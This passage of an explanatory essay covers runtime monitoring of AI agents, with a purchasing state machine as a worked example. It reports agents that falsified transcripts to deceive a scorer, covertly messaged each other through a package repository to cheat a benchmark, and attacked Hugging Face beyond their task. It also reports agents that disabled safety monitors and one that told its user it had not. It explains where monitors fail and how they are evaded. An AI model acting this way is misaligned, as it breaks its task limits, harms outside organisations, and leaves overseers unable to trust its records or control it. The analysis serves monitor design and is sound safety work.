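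The agents were mostly looking for information about how the benchmark was scored. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, and their messages were largely about ways to cheat. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks were ones no model had ever solved, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed in the messages.

Suppose OpenAI's engineers had verified a state machine for this setup. It might have had one event for an agent requesting a package and another for the repository delivering it. If the machine represented the repository only as a source of packages, *H* would contain no runs in which agents wrote to each other through the repository. A record of requests and deliveries would be sufficient for the rule that agents must work independently, because every run in *H* would obey it.

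The agents put messages in the names of repository entries. Wijk and colleagues note that this took only the permissions needed to install packages. A log that recorded each access as a request would have contained the same kind of event whether an agent was installing software or leaving a message, so adding states to the state machine would not have helped a monitor reading that log.

A monitor with a limit on entries per agent could have raised an alarm without modelling the messages, but it could not have shown that the agents were communicating. The part of the repository that the agents used as their main message board contained about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. About 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files, and a single file could take up thousands of entries. After reassembling them, Wijk and colleagues counted about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, with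 a few thousand more still unclassified. They estimated that less than 5 per cent of the other 18.8 million entries came from ordinary use.

If the log had also recorded the names, a monitor could have compared them with a list of real packages. The comparison would probably have flagged the first message, along with any mistyped package names. It would not have covered the other message board, which the agents had set up in the repository about five hours earlier, or the files they exchanged through services outside OpenAI.

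The agents' transcripts contained much more, including their actions, the results and the reasoning that the model wrote along the way. After discovering the board, one agent wrote, "We've found other agents!" Others wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and then took part. One transcript could have been enough to raise an alarm, although a monitor would have needed to see the whole group to measure the size of the attack. Chetan Arora, who directs education in software systems and cybersecurity at Monash University's IT faculty, told The Indian Express that none of the agents looked suspicious individually. That may be true of a log of package requests, but it is not true of the transcripts.

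### Which monitors were running

Anderson wrote that OpenAI "intentionally disabled monitoring systems" during these tests. If so, the incident would show a gap in the model of the system but would not test any monitors. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its technical report support this only in part, because they describe three kinds of monitoring:

- OpenAI deliberately ran the tests without the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests in its products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do.
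- Its chain-of-thought monitors, which examine a model's written reasoning, "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". OpenAI had used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but had not extended them to these tests.
- Its network security monitoring was running and raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July.

Anderson's statement is therefore accurate for the classifiers but misleading for the other two. The incident can't show how well chain-of-thought monitors work, because these tests had none. It does provide some evidence about the security monitoring and the people who received its alerts.

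The June alert came during an earlier wave of the same behaviour. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the repository as an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Heavy activity by the agents then crashed the repository on 4 July. The alert on 5 July led to the discovery that someone or something had gained administrator access to the repository. OpenAI rebuilt it, which also erased the messages. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

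So at least some staff had the crucial information before the attack, and the failure at that stage was in how they responded to it. Monitoring was less successful during the attack. The next alert OpenAI reports came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI also claims that the chain-of-thought monitors it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about the board for more than two days beforehand. However, OpenAI made this assessment itself, and it says it used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitors better at finding this type of behaviour. It gives no false alarm rate. The claim is therefore weak evidence about how the monitors would handle an incident OpenAI had not already studied.

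### Records that agents can change

The sufficiency condition treats the observation function as fixed. But an agent that can alter its own record partly determines what the monitor receives. Suppose the payer pays without approval and then inserts a false approval before the payment in the log. The record is "r a p", exactly as for a proper purchase, so the log is no longer sufficient for even the simplest payment rule. A monitor could still check the rule by comparing the bank's statement with a list of approvals that the payer cannot edit.

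Wijk and colleagues found altered records in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they evaluated, or about 7 per cent. These records showed an agent running one command when it had actually run another. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to recognise. In one, the transcript showed a command that should have printed a certain word, followed by a different word.

The agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to deceive an automated scorer. They had read that the benchmark's scorer checked how an agent had obtained its answer, and they assumed that it would read their transcripts. OpenAI's version of the benchmark did not include this check, so the falsified records could not have improved their scores. Wijk and colleagues report that at least 20 per cent of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their records. The Indian Express makes the stronger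 claim that about one in five tried to do so.

The 7 per cent figure is uncertain, and Wijk and colleagues expect the true share to be somewhat higher. They spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They therefore delegated much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. These reading agents missed some falsified commands, including those of the agent that had started the main message board, although the evidence was in the record and a better reader could have found it.

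More thorough tampering might leave no evidence. Wijk and colleagues could not rule this out but considered it unlikely, because they would have expected to find some cases between the crude tests and perfect concealment. Their transcripts also lacked exact times for individual actions, so they reconstructed approximate times and checked the method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved. The approximate times are good enough to follow the general course of the incident, but using them to check a rule about which of two agents acted first could easily produce the wrong verdict.

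OpenAI's technical report seems to conflict with Wijk and colleagues' main finding on tampering. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors receive. But Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, which they took to be the authoritative record. The two reports may refer to different logs or different runs, but neither explains the discrepancy. Until OpenAI explains it, it is safer to assume that such transcripts can be wrong.

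Agents have also tried to hide their activity. An October 2026 report by Asymmetric Security described agents that erased records of hacking attempts or made them inaccessible, according to The Indian Express.

### Monitors that stop reporting

An agent can leave the record intact but disable whatever reads it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* describes two such cases from OpenAI's internal coding work, which the company disclosed on 20 October 2026. On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol suppressed automatic security alerts because someone had told it not to send messages on Slack and it applied the instruction to the alerts too. On 6 October, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a safety monitor while copying code and later told the user it had not.

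Press accounts differ on what the second agent removed. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the agent removed its own monitor. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* says the agent removed OpenAI's monitoring system while migrating a program, which leaves it unclear whether the agent itself was still being monitored. Neither incident led to an attack on an outside organisation.

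OpenAI says that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but interpreted ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken them. It has no satisfying explanation yet and is testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring. The answer matters for training future models, but a monitoring system may receive no alert whether an agent is overeager or evasive.

The absence of an alert can then mean either that the agents did nothing wrong or that the monitor was not working. These call for different responses, but the security team cannot tell them apart from its record alone. One remedy is to create a harmless violation on purpose. The purchasing company could send a small unapproved payment to a test account every day and have a separate system check that the monitor flags it. If no flag appears, the monitor is broken or disabled. OpenAI says it is adding similar automated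 tests to check that its controls work. Such tests are less useful against an agent that can recognise them and let only their alerts through.

The October cases also show how hard it is to monitor everything. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began requiring chain-of-thought monitoring for all tests and training runs where its more capable models used tools. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI said it had introduced "universal monitoring of full trajectories", where a trajectory is everything an agent does and writes during a run. But according to The Korea Times, OpenAI reported several more cases in October in which agents had launched software with monitoring switched off. A monitoring requirement therefore needs an independent list of all running agents, so that someone can check which ones have no monitor.

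### Agents in different organisations

One company can, at least in principle, put monitors wherever its own agents act. It loses that ability when they deal with other companies' agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three situations:

| Situation | Who governs the agents | What this means for monitoring |
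|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | one organisation | it can require records from every agent |
| Federated governance | several organisations under agreed rules | the rules can require each to share certain records |
| Open environments | no central authority | nobody can require complete records |

Their report warns that agents from different organisations can interact in harmful ways that no single organisation's controls can reach. Arora says the resulting problem for monitors is that "half of what's happening is on someone else's system".

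Suppose the company buys through three subsidiaries, each with its own purchasing agent and log. The €2,400 order now appears as one €800 order in each log. A monitor can't check a company-wide weekly limit of €1,000 from any one log, but it can from all three if they include the supplier, amount and date. Instead of sharing complete logs, each subsidiary could report its weekly total for every supplier. The monitor would then add up the totals and check for a manager's signature where the sum was above the limit.

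Separate companies may be unwilling to share even these totals, because they reveal how much each company buys and from whom. The monitor also has to rely on the totals it receives, and a company whose agents can alter its log may report a false total without knowing it. Shared task numbers help match one company's records with another's, but, as Ferrando points out, they do not reveal what happened inside the other company's agent.

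The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how combining records can help. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer concerned about its own data. OpenAI's alert on 19 July contained nothing that pointed to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and that its own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's repository and the same account with that service. Each company had held part of the evidence for days, but they made the connection only by comparing their findings.

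Reconstructing such events afterwards is expensive. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is searching 50 petabytes of data for other unauthorised activity by its agents, which costs more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have acted against them.

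## Checking a running system against its verified model

The most direct way to find deviations is to run the verified state machine beside the live system and compare the two. This catches sequences of events that the machine rejects, which is one of the four senses in which behaviour can lie outside the machine. It can also check rules that need unbounded memory, if they are written in a richer notation than a transition table. It cannot recover distinctions that the alphabet erases, such as the split order, and it cannot compare runs, which the rule about Ann and Ben requires.

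### From log entries to letters

Turning the purchasing table into a monitor took one extra state, but connecting that monitor to a live system takes more work because the software emits messages with many fields rather than the letters *r*, *a* and *p*. Drabek, Weiss and Bauer, in *Resumption of Runtime Verification Monitors*, handle this with three-layer specifications. The bottom layer lists the messages and their parameters, the middle layer maps messages to events by setting conditions on the parameters, and the top layer is the state machine. In purchasing, the middle layer might treat a call to the bank's transfer function as *p* if the amount is positive and the recipient is a registered supplier.

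A transfer to an employee's private account doesn't meet this condition or any other, so the mapping can't label it. If the mapping drops messages it can't label, the monitor never receives this one, and it will miss any other action for which the engineers provided no letter. Adding a letter *u* for "unknown", with a dash in every row of the transition table, is safer because every unmapped message then raises a flag. The engineers then list the messages to ignore, such as status checks. However, an update that adds a new kind of message will cause a burst of false alarms. If a new version of the payer sends a receipt after each of the company's 200 daily purchases, the monitor raises 200 alarms a day until someone adds receipts to the list.

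The mapping also determines how many events one message becomes. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* that one call by an agent often makes several facts true at once. For example, a call might register a supplier, reserve money and open an order. If the mapping writes these as three successive events, and approvals expire after six events, two such calls use up the whole period. They therefore record everything that one call causes at a single point in time. They warn that mistakes here can go unnoticed, because the monitor keeps running and only the time limits drift.

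### Continuing after the first deviation

Many systems keep running after a fault and may deviate again. To detect later deviations, the monitor has to leave *flagged* and resume checking from the system's current state. That state can't be determined from the specification, which describes only correct behaviour.

After "r p", at least two answers are plausible. If the payment was a stray one, the purchase still needs its approval and the system is in *requested*. If the system skipped the approval, the purchase is over and the system is in *idle*. Drabek and colleagues compare several ways of choosing, including these:

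- *Waiting* ignores the unexpected event and stays in the current state.
- *Nearest* jumps forward to the closest state that accepts the event and continues from there.
- *Expected behaviour* treats every state as possible. Each further event rules out the states that do not accept it. When none is left, the monitor reports another deviation and starts again with all states.

Here is how many flags each method raises on three purchasing runs:

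| | r p a p (stray payment) | r p r a p (skipped approval) | r p p (two unapproved payments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual deviations | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Waiting | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Nearest | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Expected behaviour | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Waiting fails on the skipped approval because the checker stays in *requested* and reports the next normal request as a fault. Nearest fails on the stray payment because the checker treats the purchase as finished and then reports the real approval as a fault.

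With Expected behaviour, there is guaranteed to be at least one deviation between one flag and the next. Without a deviation, the system would have followed the machine's arrows and its true state would have survived every elimination, so the monitor could not have run out of possible states. But the method can miss a deviation while several states are still possible. In "r p p", the monitor has just reset when the second payment arrives. It raises no flag because one of the possible states is *approved*, which accepts a payment.

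Drabek and colleagues tested the methods on 220 generated state machines with up to 360 states, using runs with 80 million artificial deviations in total. They measured precision, the share of reported deviations that were real, and recall, the share of real deviations that the monitor reported. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. Each run contained about 20 deviations, so a monitor that stops after reporting the first has perfect precision but a recall of about 5 per cent.

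Expected behaviour had a precision of 98.8 per cent. This rose to 99.95 per cent when the monitor had to identify the system's state twice, from separate stretches of events, before relying on it. On a small subscription service with four states, the F1 scores were 0.56 for waiting, 0.71 for nearest and 0.99 for expected behaviour, the last of which implies a recall of at least 97 per cent. Waiting was perfect when the only faults were superfluous messages, but had the worst precision for most other kinds of fault.

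These results are very good, but every artificial deviation used an event that the machine did not allow in its current state, so a monitor that knew the state could always have caught it. The averages also do not show the monitor's weakness when deviations come in quick succession. This matters in purchasing because software that retries a failed payment may well send several in a row. I would run the payments counter alongside the resuming monitor because the counter works without an estimate of the system's state. After "r p p", its value is −2.

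If nobody needs an answer during the run, a program can analyse the finished log. Conformance checking, a technique for comparing business processes with their models, usually works this way. One version looks for the fewest insertions and deletions that turn the log into a permitted run. It repairs "r p r a p" by inserting one approval and "r p a p" by deleting the first payment, so each repair also suggests what went wrong. The search takes a lot of computation, though Drabek and colleagues note that a version with a limited search could run live, a fixed number of events behind the system. In their tests, this method scored 0.93 on the subscription service, below expected behaviour. It had trouble with random jumps to distant parts of the machine, which take several edits to explain.

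### Checking the assumptions behind the proof

The purchasing proof also depends on things outside the agents, such as a network that delivers each message once. Assumption monitoring checks whether the real environment behaves as the proof assumes.

The cruise control described earlier shows why engineers make such assumptions. It has four yes-or-no inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. That makes 16 combinations at each step, or 12 if we assume the driver never presses both pedals at once. Over ten steps, the assumption cuts the number of possible input sequences by a factor of about 18, from 1.1 trillion to 62 billion.

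In their work on autonomous systems, Ferrando and colleagues write the assumption down once and use it to generate both the simulated environment for the model checker and a monitor for the real environment. This ensures that the proof and the monitor use the same version of the assumption. If the monitor detects both pedals being pressed during testing, the developers revise the assumption, repeat the proof and test again. If this happens on the road, the system should hand control to a person or to a simpler failsafe.

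A broken assumption gives early warning of possible harm, but harm does not always follow. If the network delivers a payment instruction twice, an assumption monitor flags the duplicate before the payer acts on it. The payer may then ignore the duplicate and no money goes missing, but the company has learnt that its proof does not cover this network. The method's main limit is that it checks only the assumptions somebody has written down. Engineers who never thought of a package repository as a place to leave messages would not have written down the assumption that agents can't leave them there.

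Physical systems need a version of this check that handles continuous quantities, such as a car's speed. ModelPlex, developed by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, uses a verified model of such a system to derive a condition on successive measurements. For a car, the condition might relate position and speed at the start and end of each control cycle. If the measurements satisfy it, the car has moved as the model permits, and the safety proof applies to its actual motion. ModelPlex can also check a controller's decision before it takes effect, so that a safe fallback such as braking can replace a decision that fails the check.

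### Writing rules that need more memory

Ferrando and colleagues write their assumptions as trace expressions, a notation designed for monitors. An expression describes a set of runs. The simplest, $\varepsilon$, contains only the empty run, and $r{:}T$ means a request followed by any run of $T$. Other operators combine expressions:

- $S \cdot T$ joins a run of $S$ to a run of $T$.
- $S \vee T$ allows a run of either.
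- $S \wedge T$ allows only runs that belong to both.
- $S \mid T$ interleaves a run of $S$ with a run of $T$ in any way.

An expression may also refer to itself, which allows repetition. Together, these operators can describe languages that are not context-free. As an example, let the company process its orders in batches: some number of requests, then the same number of approvals, then the same number of payments. The permitted runs are $r^n a^n p^n$. A stack can match approvals to requests by removing one entry for each approval, but it is then empty when the payments begin. A trace expression can state the rule as two matching conditions:

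$$T = (X \cdot P) \wedge (R \cdot Y)$$

$$X = \varepsilon \vee r{:}(X \cdot a{:}\varepsilon) \qquad P = \varepsilon \vee p{:}P$$

$$R = \varepsilon \vee r{:}R \qquad Y = \varepsilon \vee a{:}(Y \cdot p{:}\varepsilon)$$

Each request that $X$ adds on the left comes with an approval on the right, so $X$ describes requests followed by equally many approvals. $Y$ does the same for approvals and payments. $P$ allows any number of payments and $R$ any number of requests. Thus $X \cdot P$ requires as many approvals as requests, $R \cdot Y$ requires as many payments as approvals, and $\wedge$ requires both. (This describes runs that end. The expression also permits a run in which requests never stop.)

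The monitor's current state is an expression, which the monitor rewrites after each event. After "r r", the first half is $X \cdot a{:}\varepsilon \cdot a{:}\varepsilon \cdot P$, so two approvals must come before any payment, or more if further requests arrive. After "r r a a", the first half is $P$ and the second half is $Y \cdot p{:}\varepsilon \cdot p{:}\varepsilon$. Exactly two payments can now follow, and the monitor flags a third because it fits no rewriting rule.

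The expression grows with every open request, so this monitor has no fixed memory limit. A programmer could get the same result with two counters. The notation is still useful because engineers can read the rule separately from the code that checks it and combine it with other rules without writing a new monitor.

### Dividing one protocol among several monitors

To avoid the bottleneck of a single monitor, engineers can give each agent its own. They derive each local monitor by projection, which keeps only the events in the global protocol that involve that agent. Projection preserves only some of the protocol's rules.

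In purchasing, the requester sends a request to the approver, the approver sends an approval to the payer, and the payer sends a payment to the bank. The approver takes part in both requests and approvals, so its monitor can check their order. The payer's monitor can check that approval comes before payment in the same way. But the purchasing machine also requires each new request to wait for the previous payment. No agent takes part in both requests and payments, so no local monitor can check this rule. Suppose a run consists of a request, an approval, a second request and a payment, in that order. The requester's monitor receives the two requests, the approver's receives the requests and the approval, the payer's receives the approval and the payment, and the bank's receives only the payment. All four monitors accept the run, but a central monitor flags the second request.

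The DecAMon algorithm of Ferrando and colleagues searches the protocol for such gaps, which they call critical points. A critical point is a pair of events that share no agent, where the protocol requires one to follow the other or allows only one of the two. The algorithm closes each gap by putting an agent from each event under the same monitor. Here, monitoring the payer and the approver together would be enough. Their shared monitor receives the full run "r a r p" and flags the third event. The requester and the bank can keep separate monitors.

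### One machine per agent

Designers of monitors for language-model agents face the same choice. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that records three kinds of event: cognitive events such as a new goal, actions such as a tool call, and coordination events such as a message to another agent. Engineers write rules about the order and timing of these events, and the system turns each rule into a finite state machine. It keeps separate copies of these machines for each agent, identified by the agent's number. Most rules cover fewer than ten events, partly so that people can audit them.

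One of their rules says that a bank transfer needs a manager's approval within 60 seconds. To see what separate machines can miss, add a second payer to the purchasing system and let a fault send each approval to both payers. Both then pay for the same order:

| Monitor | Events it receives | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | request | accepts |
| Approver | request, approval | accepts |
| Payer 1 | approval, payment | accepts |
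| Payer 2 | approval, payment | accepts |
| Whole group | request, approval, payment, payment | flags the second payment |

Each payer paid once, after a genuine approval. The 60-second rule does not help, since the same approval satisfies both payers' machines. A monitor for the whole group needs only the original purchasing table.

Wang and colleagues say that MI9 can also apply containment to groups of agents that jointly break a policy without any one agent breaking it. However, the part of MI9 that checks sequences tracks each agent separately, so another component would have to find the violation. Events that arrive too late can also cause false alarms, although Wang and colleagues claim they can only cause missed violations. Under their own rule, if the manager approves a transfer in time but the record of the approval is badly delayed, the 60 seconds run out and the machine reports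 a violation that did not happen.

In tests on 1,033 artificial scenarios, MI9 detected 99.81 per cent of violations. Two combinations of existing tools detected 93.98 and 68.52 per cent. I would not put much weight on these figures, because Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, generated the monitoring logs and judged the results. MI9 also scored only 0.578 for intervention, the share of harmful attempts blocked while the agents ran. Intervention matters more than detection for a payment that the bank can't reverse.

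### Rules that span several calls

AgentSpec, another system for controlling language-model agents, uses rules made up of a trigger, a condition and a response. A purchasing rule might be: when the payer calls the transfer function (trigger) with an amount above €1,000 (condition), ask a manager (response). According to Ferrando, AgentSpec can enforce rules on several kinds of agent. Kekatos and colleagues classify it as a layer that judges each call separately and argue that such layers can't detect violations that arise only from a combination of calls.

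They illustrate the problem with an agent that plans medical evacuations for an army. The agent requests a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, changes the cargo description and sends the aircraft across. Each call is permissible on its own, but the new description mentions ammunition, which a marked medical aircraft must not carry over the line. To refuse the crossing, a monitor needs the aircraft's location, the history of its marking and the wording of the cargo description.

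Kekatos and colleagues use one monitor for places, one for timing and order, and one for text. All three read the same stream of events, and the most serious verdict normally determines the outcome. In each of two simulated military settings, they ran nine attacks and nine harmless sequences. Every attack succeeded without monitoring, but all three monitors together stopped every attack and blocked no harmless action. Using only one or two of the monitors let a substantial share of the attacks through.

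This is good evidence that the monitors complement each other on these attacks, but eighteen sequences per setting are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. The results in the two settings were identical for every combination of monitors, so the second setting adds little independent evidence. The text monitor was only a list of keywords, which an attacker could avoid by calling the ammunition something else.

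In *SpecGuard*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) put more work into turning text into events. SpecGuard monitors conversations between a user and a single language model for jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model into giving harmful help. Text-matching rules label each exchange with whichever of 15 letters apply, such as "the user states a harmful objective", "the user asks to continue" and "the reply contains procedural detail". SpecGuard then checks for ten forbidden patterns, each written as a state machine with at most three states. In one pattern, the user states a harmful objective, then in the next exchange asks to continue and receives substantive help.

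On three public benchmarks with 10,075 conversations in total, SpecGuard had F1 scores between 0.94 and 0.98. The best of four language models trained to detect harmful content scored between 0.65 and 0.76. Those models judged each exchange separately, so the comparison partly measures the value of memory. Li and colleagues measured this more directly by switching off the patterns that span two exchanges. On one English benchmark, SpecGuard found 172 more harmful conversations with those patterns than without them, and raised 14 more false alarms.

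Their proof shows that each state machine implements its rule exactly once the letters are given, but not that the letters describe the conversation correctly. On the same English benchmark, SpecGuard flagged 10.7 per cent of the harmless conversations, although its state machines made no formal errors. A purchasing company would have the same problem if its approver answered in free text and the monitor had to decide whether "fine by me, if Finance agrees" is an *a*. It would be better to have the approver press a button than write a reply.

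### Blocking a step before it takes effect

A monitor that reads the log of completed payments can only report an unapproved payment after the money has gone. To prevent the payment, the monitor must receive the request while the software still holds it. Ferrando's system, AgenticRV, distinguishes *observation events*, which report that something has happened, from *decision events*, which signal that an operation is waiting for permission.

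Small connecting programs called adapters produce these events. AgenticRV has adapters for the LangGraph framework and for two protocols: MCP, which agents use to call tools, and A2A, which they use to call other agents. Each monitor receives its own selection of the events and can use its own kind of logic. The system translates the monitors' verdicts into common terms such as "permit" and "reject". A policy then combines the verdicts into a decision, which the adapter carries out. Engineers can therefore replace a monitor without rewriting the workflow.

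The main experiment used an agent workflow for responding to computer incidents. One monitor checked timing: a repair needed an approval within the last six steps and a saved checkpoint within the last three. It also used a yes-or-no label to check whether a report contained a secret. The other monitor read the report's actual text and destination. Ferrando scripted seven sequences of actions with 34 requests, of which 6 were unsafe:

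| Active monitors | Unsafe requests carried out (of 6) | Safe requests blocked (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 0 |
| timing only | 2 | 0 |
| report only | 2 | 0 |
| both | 0 | 0 |

The timing monitor missed a report to an unapproved destination and a secret report with the wrong label, while the report monitor missed the absent and outdated approvals. Ferrando also ran the workflow four times with a small language model choosing the actions, and the timing monitor blocked what it should have. Four runs show that the parts work together, but not how often such an agent would attempt something unsafe. The delay was small, with a guarded tool call taking 0.30 milliseconds without monitors and 1.17 milliseconds with eight trivial ones, though real monitors would add their own computing time.

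Blocking also makes it easier to continue after a deviation. If the payer tries to pay in *requested* and the software blocks the call, no money moves and the purchase stays in *requested*. The monitor's record of the purchase is still correct, so waiting is the right way to resume. A monitor with a trap state would refuse every later payment, including properly approved ones. Ferrando recommends checking each new request against the effects that have actually occurred, and keeping blocked attempts in a separate record for auditors.

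He proves that this prevents every forbidden effect under four conditions. Let $L$ be the set of permitted sequences of completed effects, which must again be prefix-closed and include the empty sequence. If $u$ is the sequence completed so far and $x$ is the effect waiting for permission, the conditions are:

1. Every effect passes through a point where the software can hold it.
2. The software handles decisions and effects one at a time, so that the check uses the true $u$.
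3. A monitor that the software must consult before releasing $x$ rejects it whenever $ux$ is not in $L$.
4. A rejection, or a failure of the monitor, actually stops the effect.

The proof is by induction. The sequence of completed effects starts empty, and the empty sequence is permitted. A blocked effect leaves the sequence unchanged. A released effect extends it to $ux$, which is in $L$ by the third and fourth conditions. The sequence is therefore always in $L$.

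The proof's conditions are hard to satisfy. A payer that knows the bank's password can break the first condition by bypassing the guarded transfer function. Kekatos and colleagues found a similar gap in their own system, where three tools could store a record in a forbidden place without going through the check on places. In October, OpenAI reported agents that launched software with monitoring switched off, which would also break the first condition.

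The two payers show how the second condition can fail. If both ask for permission at the same moment, the monitor may check each request against "r a" and release both, even though "r a" covers the whole group. The software has to record one payment before it considers the next. The third condition requires trustworthy evidence. In another of Kekatos and colleagues' experiments, a forged authorisation satisfied a rule that should have stopped the agent.

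The fourth condition can delay legitimate payments, because the software must hold a payment whenever the monitor crashes or takes too long to respond. If a company releases payments during an outage to keep its suppliers happy, it loses the guarantee, and an agent that can crash the monitor can then pay whomever it likes.

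## Detecting departures from learned behaviour

A monitor built from a state machine or a written rule needs someone to specify which runs are permitted. Often nobody has done this, or the specification leaves out most of what the system does. Engineers can instead record the system for a while, learn what it usually does and flag whatever differs. A monitor learned this way might catch faults nobody anticipated, such as a payer that suddenly starts paying at three in the morning, but how well it works depends on what the recordings contain.

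### Building a machine from recorded runs

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) builds state machines from the logs of language-model agents. It first turns each message into a symbol, usually the name of the tool that the agent called. For example, a log might contain 1,000 purchases, each recorded as a separate run. The events are "r a p" in 990 of the runs and "r r a p" in the other 10, where the requester asked twice.

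1. Build a prefix tree, in which every distinct beginning of a run is a state. This log gives seven states: the empty run, "r", "r a", "r a p", "r r", "r r a" and "r r a p".
2. Merge all states that end in the same event. "r" and "r r" both end in a request, so they become one state. Four states remain: the start, *r*, *a* and *p*. The result always has one state more than the alphabet has letters.
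3. Drop any transition that occurred only once in the whole log, unless it is the only way out of its state.

The prefix tree accepts only the beginnings of runs already in the log. Merging adds a loop from *r* to itself, so the final machine also accepts "r r r a p", which never occurred. Without some such generalisation, the monitor would flag nearly everything. In one of the datasets, which contains 2,000 runs of a programming agent called SWE-agent, 82 per cent of runs followed a path that no other run did.

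The learned machine is more tolerant than the one the engineers verified, which raised two false alarms a day over repeated requests. It also tracks only the most recent event. If several orders can be open at once and the log contains two approvals followed by two payments, the machine allows an approval to follow an approval, and a payment to follow either an approval or a payment. It therefore accepts one approval followed by three payments, two of which have no approval.

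Cho and colleagues applied the method to twelve public datasets of agents that write software, browse websites, operate computers and phones, or serve customers. The alphabets had 6 to 42 letters, so the machines had 7 to 43 states, and each took at most about a tenth of a second to build. To test a machine on new runs, they measured replay fitness, $k/T$, where $T$ is the number of events in the run and $k$ is the number for which the machine has a transition. Average fitness was at least 0.997 on every dataset.

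The machines rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9 per cent of real runs with the events shuffled. When a single event was missing, as would happen if an approval were skipped, they rejected fewer runs, between 61 and 98 per cent depending on the dataset.

### Why more examples do not settle the rule

E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no procedure can identify every regular language from positive examples alone, that is, only from sequences that belong to the language.

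The argument works for a very simple family of rules, in which a requester may make at most $n$ purchases, for some unknown $n$, or any number. A learner receives permitted runs and revises its guess after each one. Suppose it receives runs with one purchase until it guesses "at most one", then runs with two purchases until it guesses "at most two", and so on. It must eventually make each of these guesses, since each might be correct. But if the process never ends, the runs are exactly what the unlimited rule would produce, and the learner never settles on that rule. If a learner instead guesses "any number" early and the true limit is two, no permitted run will ever contradict its guess.

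A learner has to assume something about the language. Cho and colleagues assume that only the latest event matters, and they claim to recover only the observed steps, not the process that produced them. They also ran older algorithms that show what can happen without such an assumption. With no examples of forbidden sequences, EDSM merged all its states into one, which accepts every sequence. RPNI merged so few states that its model of SWE-agent had 59,510 and could follow only 65 per cent of the events in new runs, although a two-minute time limit stopped it early.

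Even if the assumption is right, the log must be long enough to include rare but legitimate steps. Cho and colleagues show that if a machine has $m$ transitions and each appears in at least a share $s$ of independent runs, then

$$N \ge \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{m}{\delta}$$

runs contain all of them with probability at least $1-\delta$. The purchasing machine has four transitions, the rarest being the repeated request, in 1 per cent of purchases. For 95 per cent confidence, the company needs about 438 purchases, or just over two days of logs. A legitimate step that occurs in one purchase out of 10,000 would take about 43,800 purchases, or seven months. The formula is slightly optimistic because the third step of the construction discards a transition that has occurred only once.

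### Scoring runs that the machine accepts

Accepting or rejecting a run is almost useless for finding failed tasks. Cho and colleagues measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Replay fitness scored about 0.50, roughly what guessing would give, while a perfect ranking would score 1.

About 84 per cent of the SWE-agent runs failed, yet the average fitness on new runs was 0.999, so the failed runs must also have replayed almost perfectly. One reason is that the training logs included failed runs, but excluding them would not always help. On three customer-service datasets from the benchmark tau2-bench, machines built separately from successes and failures had identical structures. On SWE-agent, the machine built from failures had 60 transitions and the one built from successes had 16, but there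 were about five times as many failures, so part of the difference may be due to sample size.

A monitor can still ask how probable an accepted run is. Let $C(q,x)$ be the number of times event $x$ followed state $q$ in the training log, and let $|\Sigma|$ be the number of letters. The estimated probability of $x$ after $q$ is

$$\hat P(x \mid q) = \frac{C(q,x)+1}{\sum_{x'} C(q,x') + |\Sigma|}.$$

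The added 1 prevents a step that never occurred from having probability zero. The cross-entropy of a run is its average surprise per event, in bits:

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 \hat P(x_t \mid q_t).$$

For the log of 1,000 purchases, the scores are:

| Purchase | Replay fitness | Cross-entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| r a p | 1 | 0.01 |
| r r a p (repeated request) | 1 | 1.64 |
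| r p (no approval) | 0.5 | 4.99 |
| r a p p (duplicate payment) | 0.75 | 0.40 |

The first three scores are sensible, but the duplicate payment scores lower than a harmless repeated request. Every run in the log ended with a payment, so the machine has no data on what follows one, and the formula gives all three letters equal probability. Adding an event that marks the end of each purchase would fix this, because the log would then contain 1,000 examples of what follows a payment. Averaging can also hide a violation. In a run of 1,000 events, one payment without approval adds only about 0.01 bits to the average. Cho and colleagues therefore also use the largest single surprise in a run, among other measures.

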